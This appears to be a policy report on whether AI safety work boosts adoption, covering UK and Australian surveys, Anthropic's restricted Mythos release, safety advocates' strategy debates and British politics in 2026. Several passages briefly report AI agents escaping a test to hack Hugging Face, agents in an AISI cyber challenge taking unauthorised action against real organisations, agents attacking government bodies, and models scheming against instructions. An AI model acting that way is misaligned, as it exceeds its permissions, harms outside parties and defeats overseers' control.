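| Source | Who answered | What they were asked about | Most common answer |
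|---|---|---|---|
| Gilbert and Zandermann | UK adults, users and non-users | Barriers to using generative AI | Lack of trust in AI content, 38% |
| DSIT | UK firms, mostly non-users | What prevents adoption, or did in the past | No use identified, 71% |
| YouGov | UK firms, mostly users | Barriers to adopting AI | Accuracy or reliability, 39% |
| Leaver | Australian firms not intending to adopt AI within a year | Why they do not intend to | Distrust or a wish for human control, 65% |

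YouGov's *Business Sentiment Tracker* asked British firms, 64% of which already used AI to some extent, what kept them from embracing it fully. Firms cited accuracy most often, followed by data privacy and security at 29%. Only 17% said AI was not relevant to them, compared with the 71% of firms in DSIT's survey that had found no use for it. In both surveys, 22% of firms cited ethical concerns, but these ranked third in one and seventh in the other.

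The contrast between the two British surveys makes sense, because a firm learns about AI's mistakes by using it, while a firm that has never tried AI is more likely to say it has no need for it. Distrust may therefore affect how much a firm uses AI more than whether it starts. The answer options also matter, since only YouGov's survey let firms choose inaccuracy.

A June survey of businesses by Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS, 2026) included the official question closest to the safety advocates' claim. Firms could say that a lack of trust in the "safety or transparency" of AI products had prevented or delayed adoption in the previous three months. In its published analysis, ONS instead highlighted a lack of expertise, which about 18% of firms with 100 to 249 employees named, and cost, which 7% to 14% of firms named, depending on their size. Among firms with at least ten employees,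 41% reported no barriers.

But the question covers only three months, so a firm that rejected AI two years earlier could truthfully answer that it had not tried to adopt any, and its reason for rejecting AI would not be counted. The question is more useful for learning what delays firms that are currently interested in AI than for learning why others lost interest.

### Use rose while doubts remained

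The share of British firms with at least ten employees that use AI rose from about 12% in September 2023 to about 35% in June 2026, according to the ONS. DSIT's *Public Engagement Survey* (2026) covered more than 30,000 adults between November 2025 and March 2026. It found that 59% had used generative AI in the previous three months and 74% were concerned that the information AI produced might be wrong. Some people must have been in both groups, because the two figures add up to more than 100%.

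Businesses were also willing to use a technology they had doubts about. The *UK Business Data Survey 2026* (2026), which DSIT commissioned from Ipsos, covered 4,450 businesses, including people working alone. Of those that handled digital data, 41% used AI, but 73% said they would be uncomfortable if outside developers trained AI models on their data. Only 17% of the AI users had any policy or guidelines on it, and most of these were informal. Most firms that used AI had adopted it before putting safeguards in place, which one would not expect if distrust were the main obstacle.

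Even so, British adoption might have grown faster if people had trusted AI more. The Australian figures fit the industry's claim better. Leaver reports that 43% of small and medium-sized firms had adopted AI in the quarter when distrust topped the list, compared with 45% in the quarter before. But a difference of two percentage points between two quarters could easily be due to chance, and AI's supposed irrelevance to many firms could equally explain a standstill.

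British firms' use of AI has also deepened less than the growth in adoption suggests. ONS found that the average firm using AI had gone from using 1.4 types of AI technology in 2023 to only 1.6, and that 10% of these firms used AI extensively. Doubts about reliability could be one reason. In DSIT's research, 67% of AI-using firms said that people significantly checked or contributed to what AI produced, and another 17% reported some checking or contribution. This takes staff time, so an AI system that made fewer mistakes would be worth more to a firm that already used AI.

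This is a better economic argument for safety work than the claim that distrust keeps firms away from AI. It is probably strongest for AI agents, which are less useful if an employee has to approve every step. In DSIT's research, only 7% of AI-using firms used agents. About 32% of the firms using or planning to use them reported significant barriers, compared with 18% for text generation. But the sample for agents was 194 firms, and the barriers could have been cost or a lack of skills.

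Greater trust can also make AI use less safe. A firm may stop checking an agent's work because testers have shown that the agent stays within its permissions, or because nothing has gone wrong for six months. Either way, the firm would save the same staff time and count as a successful adopter in a government survey. A few firms DSIT interviewed had already stopped checking or had never started. One large manufacturing, farming or energy business used ChatGPT for time-saving tasks with, in its view, "no oversight required".

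### Does using AI create trust?

Trust may also be a result of adoption. Gilbert and Zandermann found that 56% of workers who had not used generative AI in the past year saw it mainly as a risk to society, compared with 26% of those who used it at work every week. After they adjusted for age, education, gender, income, occupation and ethnicity, weekly users were still 20% more likely than others to see AI as an opportunity.

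This is a correlation from a single poll. Users could be more optimistic than non-users simply because optimists are more likely to try AI, even if using it changes nobody's mind. Gilbert and Zandermann accept that trust may lead to use and use may lead to trust. They also found that experience was not enough by itself. People who named distrust of AI content as a barrier were 13% less likely to see AI as an opportunity for society, even after adjusting for how often they used it.

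If use creates trust, a minister who wants more adoption has cheaper options than safety research. The government could pay for training or show firms how similar businesses use AI. Firms have asked for this kind of help. In August 2026, National Australia Bank's *Beyond the Hype* reported what small and medium-sized businesses said would encourage them to try AI or make them more confident about it. The most popular answer, at 32%, was a working example from a business like theirs. A free short course got 18%, and 16% wanted to be shown how to keep their data private and secure, while 23% said they did not want or need AI.

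The bank's ranking is less reliable than it appears. In all eight industries it lists separately, the share of firms choosing the working example was below the overall 32%, and the share choosing a tool to analyse their business data was above the overall 17%. The totals must therefore depend heavily on industries that are not in the list. However, in DSIT's interviews, some British firms without plans to use AI also wanted to see it succeed in a business of their own size and industry, and saw such examples as a way to build trust.

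A working example can give people good reason to trust an ordinary product. A shopkeeper, for example, can see whether the software gets the stock count right. But a working example provides almost no evidence about the risk of rare disasters.

### Would rules or audits change anyone's mind?

Gilbert and Zandermann cite research by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, in which more than 70% of British adults said that laws and regulations would make them more comfortable with AI. That share rose by about ten percentage points between late 2022 and late 2024. Most people also thought the government should ensure that AI is safe rather than leave it to private companies.

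People can become more comfortable with AI without using it more. British firms' use of AI nearly tripled after September 2023, even though Labour's promised law on the most powerful models had not appeared by the end of 2025. Clear rules might have a greater effect on cautious professions. One architecture practice told DSIT's interviewers that it did not know who would be liable if an AI tool made a mistake in a building design. A law that settled liability could well persuade architects to use such tools, but it would not need to mention catastrophic risk.

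Trust also depends on what AI is used for. In Ipsos polling from 2023 and 2024, people were most comfortable with using AI to improve traffic flow, where the comfortable outnumbered the uncomfortable by 53 percentage points. They were least comfortable with using it to target political advertising, where the uncomfortable outnumbered the comfortable by 57 points. (Gilbert and Zandermann call the difference between the two a 56-point swing, but it is 110 points.) The same model could be used in both systems, but testing it for dangerous capabilities would be unlikely to reassure someone who objects to the advertising itself.

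Surveys are a poor way to find out whether an audit increases sales, because people are bad at predicting their own purchases. An experiment would be more convincing. Researchers could offer the same AI agent to three randomly chosen groups of firms:

1. The first group would receive an ordinary product description.
2. The second would also learn that an independent auditor had checked the agent's accuracy and data security.
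3. The third would learn all this, and that specialists had tested the underlying model for help with weapons and for attempts to evade human control.

If more firms in the second group bought the agent than in the first, the audit raised trust enough to increase sales. The difference between the second and third groups matters more to people worried about catastrophe. If that difference was close to zero, customers were paying for reliability and ignoring the tests for catastrophic risk. A developer that cared only about sales would then have no reason to pay for those tests.

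Even a perfect audit would probably have little effect on firms that see no use for AI. It might have more effect on firms that already use AI and are deciding whether to trust it with more important work.

### Fears that do not stop people from using AI

The poll for the Tony Blair Institute did find one fear closer to catastrophic risk. Gilbert and Zandermann report that 59% of adults saw AI as a risk to Britain's national security. Fewer people named any single barrier to using AI, and slightly fewer had used generative AI in the past year. Many people evidently use AI even though they think it could endanger the country.

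Using AI is consistent with fearing its misuse. If someone fears that criminals will use AI to attack hospitals, refusing to let a chatbot draft their emails would not make an attack any less likely, and they would have to write the emails themselves. Distrust of a chatbot's answers does give people a reason not to use it, because they can avoid a wrong answer by not asking the question.

So people who fear bad products can choose not to buy them, but people who fear a catastrophe mostly have to act through their votes. This fits the Ada Lovelace and Turing finding that people expect the government to ensure safety. The finding also suggests that advocates could find public support for work on catastrophic risk without showing that the risk reduces sales.

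A disaster might be an exception, because it could frighten people away from AI altogether. Gilbert and Zandermann compare this with nuclear power in Germany, where the government announced that it would close all the country's reactors after the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan. They want governments to prevent "Fukushima moments" for AI. The comparison is reasonable, but it concerns a decision by a government under political pressure, rather than a choice by German households to stop buying electricity they distrusted.

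### A model that Anthropic chose not to sell widely

When Anthropic announced Mythos on 7 April 2026, it restricted access to the model, giving up wide sales to limit the danger from its hacking abilities. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, reports that the company wanted to give the software industry time to prepare. The model had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

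The organisations that got early access belonged to Project Glasswing, a programme that came with $100 million in credits for using the model. Carvão (2026), in *Five Reasons Anthropic Kept Its Cybersecurity Breakthrough Invite-Only*, lists Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation among them. Carvão calls the decision a departure from how companies had previously released their leading models.

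Anthropic restricted Mythos because it was too good at finding software flaws, not because customers distrusted it. The people most at risk were those who relied on vulnerable software, whether or not they were Anthropic's customers. According to Gaugr, more than 99% of the flaws Mythos had found were still unrepaired in mid-April. Economists call harm to people outside a transaction an externality. A buyer and seller who trust each other completely can still cause one, so more trust between them would not have made the release safer.

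But Anthropic also stood to gain from limiting the release of Mythos. Some of the world's largest technology companies got to try the model early, and may have become better customers as a result. Announcing that a model is too dangerous for general release also advertises the ability that makes it dangerous, which was Mythos's main selling point. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, promoted Mythos as Anthropic's most advanced model to date and recommended it to security teams for defensive work in *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026).

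Still, Anthropic presumably gave up some revenue by turning other customers away, so the restriction is better evidence that it took the danger seriously than any statement about trust would be. It is weaker evidence of what other developers would do, because a company that markets itself on safety has more to lose from a disaster involving its own model.

### The general release nine weeks later

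The restriction on this class of model did not last long. On 9 June, according to the unofficial site mythos.one, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which remained restricted, but Fable 5 automatically passes high-risk requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. These are requests about cybersecurity, biology or distillation, which means training another model to copy the abilities of the first.

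In this case, a safeguard made wider adoption possible by letting Anthropic sell most of the model's abilities to the public while giving less help with the riskiest tasks. Without some way to handle dangerous requests, Anthropic would have had to keep the model restricted or accept the danger of selling it to everyone. A safety team could fairly tell the company's executives that its work helped bring a product to market.

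But safeguards of this kind can make a product worse for honest customers. A biologist with a legitimate question, or a security engineer trying to protect a hospital, may get an answer from an older, less capable model. These safeguards protect other people, whereas the imaginary retailer improved its own customers' service by correcting its chatbot's refund policy. Some customers would prefer a competitor with looser safeguards, so commercial pressure could work against this kind of safety.

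The rule on distillation has a different purpose from the other two, or at least an additional one. It protects Anthropic's income by making it harder for rivals to copy the company's work cheaply. It may also keep dangerous abilities from spreading to models without safeguards. Here the company's commercial interest aligns with the public's interest in safety, whether or not customers care about either.

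A government can also make safeguards commercially necessary. Export controls like those the Trump administration briefly placed on Mythos give a developer a financial reason to build stronger safeguards even if no customer asks for them, but only while the developer believes officials would impose such controls again.

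## The dispute among safety advocates: reframe or warn directly

Few people decline to buy AI because they fear a catastrophe, so advocates who want governments to prevent one cannot rely on pressure from customers. Some advocates link the danger to goals ministers already have, such as growth or national security. Others tell legislators directly that AI could kill everyone. Since early 2025, advocates have argued about which approach works and which policies to ask for.

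### A new name for the same demands

In his 2025 essay *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This*, the policy writer Anton Leicht argued that a better label will not rescue an unpopular agenda. He wrote that the movement did so well in 2023 because politicians knew they did not understand AI and were grateful to experts who explained it, and the experts included their warnings in the explanation. Leicht credited meetings with such experts with persuading Rishi Sunak to found AISI and host the Bletchley summit.

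He thinks this approach has stopped working in the countries that matter most for AI. Politicians now believe they understand the technology, so they have less need for experts to explain it. The experts also have reputations now. An aide can quickly find out which side an expert took on SB 1047, a bitterly contested California AI safety bill, and a Republican who hears a clever security argument for a policy may still ask whether Democrats wanted the same policy last year.

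Leicht looked for other sources of political leverage and found few. Safety rules poll well, but voters do not rank them among the issues they care about most. American Democrats do not campaign on them, although Republicans associate the rules with Democrats closely enough to retaliate. Quiet deals between the parties are possible only when a policy requires little political capital, and he thinks much of what safety advocates want requires a lot.

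To show why renaming fails, Leicht imagines a "head of AI security" who asks Congress to limit open models and warns about loss of control. Members soon notice that he looks a lot like the former head of AI safety, and ask what has changed. Leicht argues that support from both parties "has to be bought" by giving up some of the old demands. One thing advocates could give up is their worry that treating AI as a national security matter will speed up an arms race. They had already added secure data centres and tough export controls to their agenda, but this had not removed the political baggage.

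He also warned them against "poisoned wins", such as sweeping state laws or alliances with environmentalists who oppose data centres. If one clause of a large state bill drove three start-ups away, opponents would blame the safety movement for years. He suggested that advocates might even publicly distance themselves from such bills.

The renamed institutes in Britain and the United States both changed what they did, though they may look like evidence against Leicht because they kept testing models for help with weapons and hacking. AISI dropped its work on bias, while CAISI began scrutinising Chinese models and defending American companies against foreign rules. In Leicht's terms, they made concessions for political fit, mostly ones that people worried about catastrophe could accept. An advocate with no such minor concessions to offer would have to give up something that matters.

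His argument applies less well to California's SB 53. The law imposes its heaviest duties only on large developers, so it is unlikely to drive out start-ups. A state law can apparently be narrow enough to avoid the backlash he feared.

### Toner's dynamism

In *We're Arguing About AI Safety Wrong* (2025), Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, offers a way to criticise safety policies fairly. Advocates could also use it to decide what to give up, if they must give something up. Toner thinks critics are wrong to call the safety movement hostile to technology or afraid of all risk. Most of the safety people she knows are early adopters who like bets with a small chance of a huge payoff.

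She finds a better criticism in a 1998 book by Virginia Postrel, *The Future and Its Enemies*. Postrel contrasts "dynamism", a world of constant creation, discovery and competition, with "stasis", a regulated world that values stability and control. Toner does not consider AI safety inherently stasist, but thinks several of its favourite ideas are:

- having few leading AI projects, ideally one, because a small number is easier to coordinate and oversee;
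- keeping dangerous capabilities in as few hands as possible;
- requiring a licence to train the most advanced models, a popular proposal in 2023 that Toner's own workshops concluded was not feasible at the time.

Her least favourite example is a philosophy paper by Nick Bostrom, which compares inventing technologies to drawing balls from an urn. Bostrom argues that if one of the balls is black, meaning a technology that would destroy civilisation, the world might need to monitor everyone constantly to survive.

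Toner accepts that catastrophic misuse or an AI takeover would end dynamism too, because she counts human agency as an essential part of it. An economy full of inventions would not be dynamic in her sense if AI ran it and people had no say. She therefore sees preventing the worst outcomes as only the first step, and thinks a government that prevented them by concentrating power in a few hands would also have failed.

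Toner's view affects which policies an advocate can support, unlike telling a minister that safety brings growth. She favours transparency, whistleblower protection, independent audits, technologies that help people defend themselves, and open models with some "precautionary friction" before developers release the most advanced ones. Companies and ministers who want AI to spread could accept most of these policies. Together, the policies also give outsiders the information to criticise a developer, unlike a private audit for one customer.

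These measures may not be enough. A published audit can reveal that a model helps people make biological weapons, but somebody still has to stop its release. Toner admits in a footnote that if black balls are real, humanity is probably doomed anyway, and says elsewhere that she does not really have solutions. Her view is most useful if most dangers are severe but manageable, so that information and competition give people time to respond. Someone who thinks the first superintelligent system would be impossible to control will want a ban, which is an extremely stasist policy.

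### The fear of safety-washing

Leicht and Toner both want safety advocates to be easier to work with, but some activists worry that AI companies already benefit too much from working with safety advocates. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* describes a fear of "safetywashing", in which AI developers use safety advocates' work to look responsible while building ever more powerful models. Felix de Simone of PauseAI US, which campaigns to halt AGI development, complained to Transformer that some safety people still divide the developers into "good guys" and "bad guys" when, in his view, all of them are in the same race to the bottom.

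Metzinger had made a similar charge against the EU's ethics guidelines, but he was describing a process he thought companies used to avoid regulation. Safety-washing can happen even when the researchers are sincere, because excellent alignment work can make an employer look more trustworthy than it is.

One way to test the charge is to ask whether the work would look different if nobody feared a catastrophe. Most of the British assurance industry would look much the same, although the think tanks that promoted it were partly thinking of catastrophic risk. AISI would look very different, and it kept working on loss of control even after its name changed. Anthropic's restriction of Mythos also does not fit the charge well, because the company gave up some sales.

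### Telling legislators about extinction

ControlAI, a campaign group founded by Andrea Miotti, chose to talk about the danger openly. It wants governments to prohibit superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human cognitive ability. It began briefing British legislators in late 2024 with no contacts in Parliament. Its policy adviser Leticia García Martínez (2025), in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, describes a method that works roughly like this:

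1. The advisers write to a legislator they have never met, and keep writing until they get a 45-minute meeting.
2. They show the legislator the 2023 statement in which AI scientists and company chiefs called reducing the risk of extinction a global priority. A campaigner has little authority on the subject, but signatories such as Geoffrey Hinton and Sam Altman have a lot.
3. They explain that developers train AI systems instead of writing them line by line, and so do not fully understand them. They also describe experiments in which models schemed against their instructions.
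4. They ask the legislator to support a campaign statement in public.
5. They ask for an introduction to a colleague.

Staffers and MPs who saw the statement early on told ControlAI that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". By mid-May 2025, one in three of the legislators ControlAI had met had signed it. García Martínez writes in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that the first ten or so signatures were the hardest to get. After 40 or 50, supporters began introducing colleagues, and MPs found it easier to sign when people they trusted already had.

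These meetings cast some doubt on Leicht's claim that politicians no longer want a tutor. García Martínez found that 80% to 85% of the parliamentarians she briefed were only somewhat familiar with AI, and that they welcomed the chance to ask "silly questions". One staffer told her that ChatGPT was only good for chicken recipes. Leicht was writing mainly about people at the top of government. British backbenchers, who each have only a handful of staff, still seem much like the politicians he remembers from 2023.

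García Martínez also objects on practical grounds to changing the message for each audience. An adviser who softens it to please one party loses the chance to convince that party of the real problem, and others find out that the message varies. She is willing to compromise on the details of a policy as long as the essential parts remain. Leicht advises nearly the reverse, because he thinks advocates have spent too much time on the message and too little on deciding which policies to give up.

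### How good is 125?

By 5 May 2026 ControlAI had 125 supporters, 93 at Westminster and 32 in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures, according to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, an assessment by lgonza and a co-author. Both writers disclose that they belong to a group that collaborates with ControlAI, which commented on their draft. The assessment reports that about 48.5% of the politicians who went into a meeting uncommitted came to support the statement. Only about three staff worked full-time on British legislators.

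That rate is impressive, but it applies to people who had agreed to a meeting about the dangers of AI. The Westminster supporters were split almost equally between the two houses, so roughly 46 of the 650 MPs, or 7%, had signed.

The assessment calls the campaign one of the fastest in recent British political history and compares it with eight others. Three of the eight also gathered named support from Westminster politicians for a specific demand. The yearly rates in the table below are each campaign's number of supporters divided by its length in years.

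| Campaign | Westminster supporters | Time | Per year | What they supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 93 | 16 months | 70 | Binding rules on the most powerful AI |
| Zero Hour | 246 | 5.5 years | 45 | A climate and nature bill |
| People's Pledge | 87 | 12 months | 87 | A referendum on EU membership |
| Friends of the Earth | 412 | 3.5 years | 118 | A climate change law |

Among Westminster legislators alone, ControlAI won supporters faster than one of these campaigns and slower than the other two. Including devolved legislators would raise its rate to 94 a year, but the other three campaigns' totals don't include any. Still, the comparison is unfair to ControlAI. The People's Pledge took up a cause that already had wide public support and a sympathetic press. Friends of the Earth had well over 100 staff and asked MPs only to sign a parliamentary motion, which commits them to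 little. ControlAI was asking for support on a subject that many of its supporters had barely thought about.

Friends of the Earth also got the law it campaigned for, while ControlAI's supporters have so far produced debates and proposals. In March 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel and a cross-party group tabled an amendment to a cyber security bill. The amendment, which ControlAI helped to draft and 11 MPs co-sponsored, would let ministers order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency.

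### Sobel's bill and the September letter

In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that AI systems had escaped a test and hacked the start-up Hugging Face, Sobel announced a more ambitious proposal in PoliticsHome's *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI*. He introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill on 8 September under a procedure that lets a backbencher make a short speech for a new law. According to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, ControlAI drew up the text, which would do four things:

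- ban the development, deployment and operation of superintelligent AI in Britain;
- let the authorities monitor and restrict work that could lead to it;
- punish offenders with large fines or prison;
- oblige the government to seek a worldwide ban.

The ban would cover systems able to damage national security by subverting or bypassing the human authorities responsible for it. This defines the danger by what a system can do to a government and does not require proof that the system could kill everyone.

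Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, asking him to back the bill and to use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to pursue an international agreement. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) lists Labour, Conservative, Liberal Democrat and Scottish National Party politicians among the signatories, as well as 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service. The letter went further than ControlAI's original statement, which asked only for binding regulation.

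On the day Sobel introduced the bill, the government told reporters that a ban was not the "right approach", though *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) adds that officials were exploring narrower measures on national security. A few weeks later Narayan, the AI minister, said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". He argued that Britain had in effect banned superintelligence already, since it lacked the energy and data centres to build such a system and copyright law made it illegal to develop a leading language model there.

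John Buyers, a lawyer at the firm CMS, said in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) that Narayan was overstating the law. A developer who trains a model on unlicensed material risks a lawsuit from the owners, which is different from a prohibition, and a developer with licences for all its material avoids that risk. Narayan's point about data centres is stronger for now, but it depends on Britain failing to build the computing capacity that the government's growth plans call for.

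Campaigners in the United States have reached a similar position. On 23 September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and to pause the most advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill, but that it is unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress. Private members' bills like Sobel's very rarely become law either.

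### Which part of the message worked?

ControlAI's success with legislators is weaker evidence for plain warnings than it looks, because the group did not rely on warnings alone. Its *Campaign Statement* first refers to the risk of extinction, then credits specialised AI with boosting "growth, innovation, and public services" before calling superintelligence a threat to national security, and finally promises that regulation will "secure the benefits" of AI. Every signatory endorsed the extinction warning, the security argument and the growth argument together, so the number of signatures cannot show which of them mattered. Showing different versions to randomly chosen legislators would be a better test.

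ControlAI's supporters also mix the arguments. In a Lords debate on superintelligence in January 2026, the opening speaker praised Britain's AI investment and claimed to be "no Luddite" before asking for safeguards, according to Parallel Parliament (2026). Sobel told the Commons that AI promised vast benefits for "the UK's prosperity", then described superintelligence as "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres". He also urged MPs to "take back control", the slogan of the Brexit campaign.

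The campaigners use the word "growth" for a different purpose than people who say that safety brings growth. Sobel and ControlAI use it to reassure listeners that most AI can continue, whereas Kyle and Raimondo used it as the reason for safety work. Evidence that safety rules slowed growth would therefore weaken Kyle's argument but not Sobel's.

Opinion polls do not settle the dispute. ControlAI commissioned YouGov polling in which 87% of the British public supported making developers prove their systems safe before release, and 79% wanted a British AI regulator. Leicht would reply that people who agree with a policy may still not base their vote on it. Politicians can find support for both claims in the polls, and García Martínez found that some politicians cared much more about polls than others.

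### What each side obtained

Advocates who worked inside governments won the larger policy gains. Transformer credits them with AISI and the similar institutes that followed, transparency rules in Joe Biden's executive order, and testing requirements in the EU's AI Act. But Trump revoked the order, and the EU has since delayed other parts of the Act.

These victories are also poor evidence for the growth argument. If Leicht is right about Sunak, AISI began after experts privately warned a prime minister about danger. The argument about trust and adoption came later and may have helped keep the institute funded and staffed under a government that cared more about growth. Both camps have warned politicians about catastrophe. In Britain they differed mostly in whether they warned ministers privately or backbenchers openly.

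ControlAI's gains are public commitments from politicians who do not run the government. lgonza reports that companies and other supporters of the AI industry had at least 530 recorded meetings with ministers about AI between late 2024 and the end of 2025, while ControlAI had about one. Ministers can fund an institute or withdraw a bill, whereas backbenchers can ask questions, sign letters and propose laws that the government then blocks. However, a politician who has publicly called superintelligence a threat would find it awkward to drop the subject when ministers lose interest.

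### Did they get in each other's way?

The campaigners have borrowed a lot from the insiders. García Martínez advises colleagues to quote the *International AI Safety Report*, the Singapore Consensus and Kyle's Munich speech when they explain loss of control. ControlAI therefore takes one of its arguments from a minister who promised that security would bring growth. Sobel cites AISI as a reason for Britain to lead on a ban, and quotes its former chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, who thinks the best plan is not to build superintelligent AI yet. *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025), written by a supporter for LabourList, calls for the institute to become the regulator.

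Help in the other direction is harder to show. Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, found that Insulate Britain's roadblocks were unpopular but drew attention to home insulation, and that more moderate groups then won policy changes. Sobel's bill could work similarly by making a smaller measure look reasonable, and ministers said they were exploring one. But September's letter arrived after a summer in which AI agents broke into other organisations' systems, and those incidents might have produced the same response without any campaign. García Martínez herself attributes some of ControlAI's progress to deepfakes and the speed of AI development.

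Leicht fears the opposite effect. In a later essay, which Transformer quotes, he argued that a popular movement would expose reasonable organisations to "association with perceived crackpot protesters". The danger is real for a movement that includes people willing to break the law. OpenAI once locked down its San Francisco offices over an alleged threat from an activist who reportedly belonged to Stop AI. Both Stop AI and PauseAI condemned violence. ControlAI's briefings and letters are very different from threats or lawbreaking, and the former ministers and peers on its list would be hard to dismiss as a fringe.

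The growth argument can also make the campaigners' work harder, because ministers can talk about growth instead. Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records that when a peer asked about AI legislation on 16 July 2026, the minister replied that AI could raise living standards "if adopted securely", and pointed to AISI and a forthcoming "regulation for growth Bill". The answer was not hostile to safety, and much of it resembled the argument of people who had spent two years linking safety to adoption, but the bill it offered was meant to drive growth.

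## Britain in 2026: from growth message to public warning

Between July and November 2026, the main change was in what ministers were willing to say about AI in public. On 16 July, a minister answered a peer's question about AI legislation by talking about living standards. On 30 November, the prime minister read MPs a warning that AI might advance faster than people's ability to control it. Parliament gave AISI no new powers between the two dates, and the institute's researchers had been writing about the same danger since at least May 2025.

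### Growth first, until the summer

Ministers began 2026 with the same growth message they had used throughout 2025. When the UK government published AISI's trends report in December 2025, officials said safe and reliable AI would support cleaner energy and more efficient public services. In a parliamentary debate that month, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *AI Safety Debate* (2025), an MP regretted that no AI bill would come in that session and asked for a stronger statutory remit for AISI.

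Ministers tended to answer such requests by talking about adoption. In July 2025 an MP asked whether Kyle planned to give AISI statutory powers. Feryal Clark, one of his junior ministers, replied that AI was the "defining opportunity of our generation" and that existing regulators should govern most AI systems at the point of use. Under that approach, regulators supervise the hospital or bank that uses a model, not the company that trained it. Clark finished with Clifford's line about fuelling "fast, wide and safe" adoption and did not say whether AISI would get statutory powers.

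A minister just back from India told a UK parliamentary committee that people too often saw a trade-off between adoption and safety, when the two overlapped a great deal. The minister listed AISI first among the "building blocks of trust". On 20 May 2026 Narayan, then one of the science department's most junior ministers, told the Commons how the government was making AI responsible. He named AISI, a wider assurance industry and regulation at the point of use, according to Westminster Brief, a site that reproduces parliamentary proceedings.

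The House of Lords heard twice in June that regulation and growth were not a trade-off. On 4 June, a minister agreed with peers on this point and offered the "regulating for growth" bill as an example (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The bill would create sandboxes, in which businesses can try out new products under controlled conditions and then sell them more widely. However, a sandbox does not give the state a right to inspect an AI model.

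When the Lords discussed national security on 16 June, the minister told peers that AISI had been one of only a handful of organisations with access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before release, and that the government was investing £1.6 billion in British AI firms and hardware. That is about 24 times the institute's annual budget, although ministers will presumably spend it over several years. A peer replied that Donald Trump had given Anthropic less than 90 minutes to cut off both models for everyone who was not an American citizen. This had happened a few days earlier, and it showed how quickly the US government could withdraw access to models while ministers were presenting early access as a British strength.

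### A summer of misbehaving agents

Andy Burnham became prime minister in July. On 28 July, security staff at the AI Security Institute (AISI) noticed unusual data leaving its research systems. Researchers had run a cyber security challenge 122 times with several models, giving the agents open internet access and switching off some safety filters. In ten of those runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report*, an agent took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. Staff contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, and the institute made it public a week later.

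The incident gave the institute first-hand evidence of the behaviour it had been studying in simulations. It was also embarrassing, because the institute advises others on controlling AI and had failed to contain its own tests. Its published account probably did more to warn the public about AI than to increase public confidence in it.

OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed incidents of their own that summer. Narayan told Reuters that he would consider regulation to force companies to test models before release if the existing arrangement stopped working. According to IT Pro's *Reports*, he said that public safety mattered more than "obsessing only with the mechanism", and called Britain's access to unreleased models "really, really unique". At that point he still thought voluntary access made a law unnecessary.

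Burnham moved Narayan to the Cabinet Office, at the centre of government, and gave him a seat at the cabinet table. Narayan's language had changed by September. On 14 September, the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) described the government's approach as focused on growth, though with important steps to reduce some risks, especially to national security. Nine days later, Narayan (2026) wrote to Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons business and science committee, that "our overriding priority is the safety and security of the British people."

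The bad news in September was enough to explain the new tone. Breese describes a growing number of reports that AI agents from American developers had attacked government bodies in Australia, the United States and Canada. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned, saying that AI companies had failed to act responsibly and that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Later that month, Burnham told his party's conference that AI would be "centre stage" when Britain took over the presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027.

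### Seventeen days without early access

On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI their new models until American agencies had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) traces the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director. Officials wanted to be sure that American systems were secure before partners received the models, though one also gave Politico a simpler reason, "Because they're American companies".

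Anthropic had already withheld its newest model, Mythos 5.1, from AISI. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that this was the second time in a month that the company had not submitted a model to the institute. Anthropic announced that only certain American organisations could use Mythos 5.1, and that it was working with the US government to extend access to partners in the US and abroad.

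Complying with the White House's request was voluntary, as was the testing scheme Trump created in June. But Anthropic had lost its foreign customers that month at less than 90 minutes' notice, so it had good reason to treat a request from Washington as more than a suggestion. AISI could offer the company useful test results and a good relationship with the British government, but had no way to penalise it for refusing.

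The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the White House had reversed its ban. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) credits lobbying by Narayan and says the decision restored access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. In *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026), Reuters saw the decision as a sign of a softer American attitude to international safety work. On 9 October, Trump's AI task force had said that developers must report security incidents involving their models.

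Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the two newspaper reports. Anthropic had withheld Mythos 5.1 before the first report, so the interruption was longer for that model.

The episode could count as a success for voluntary cooperation. A British minister recovered the institute's access in 17 days without a law, and the Americans had apparently decided that British testing was worth having. But Narayan had to persuade a foreign government as well as the companies. The same delay could be too long if the next dispute comes when relations with Washington are bad, or just before the release of a dangerous model.

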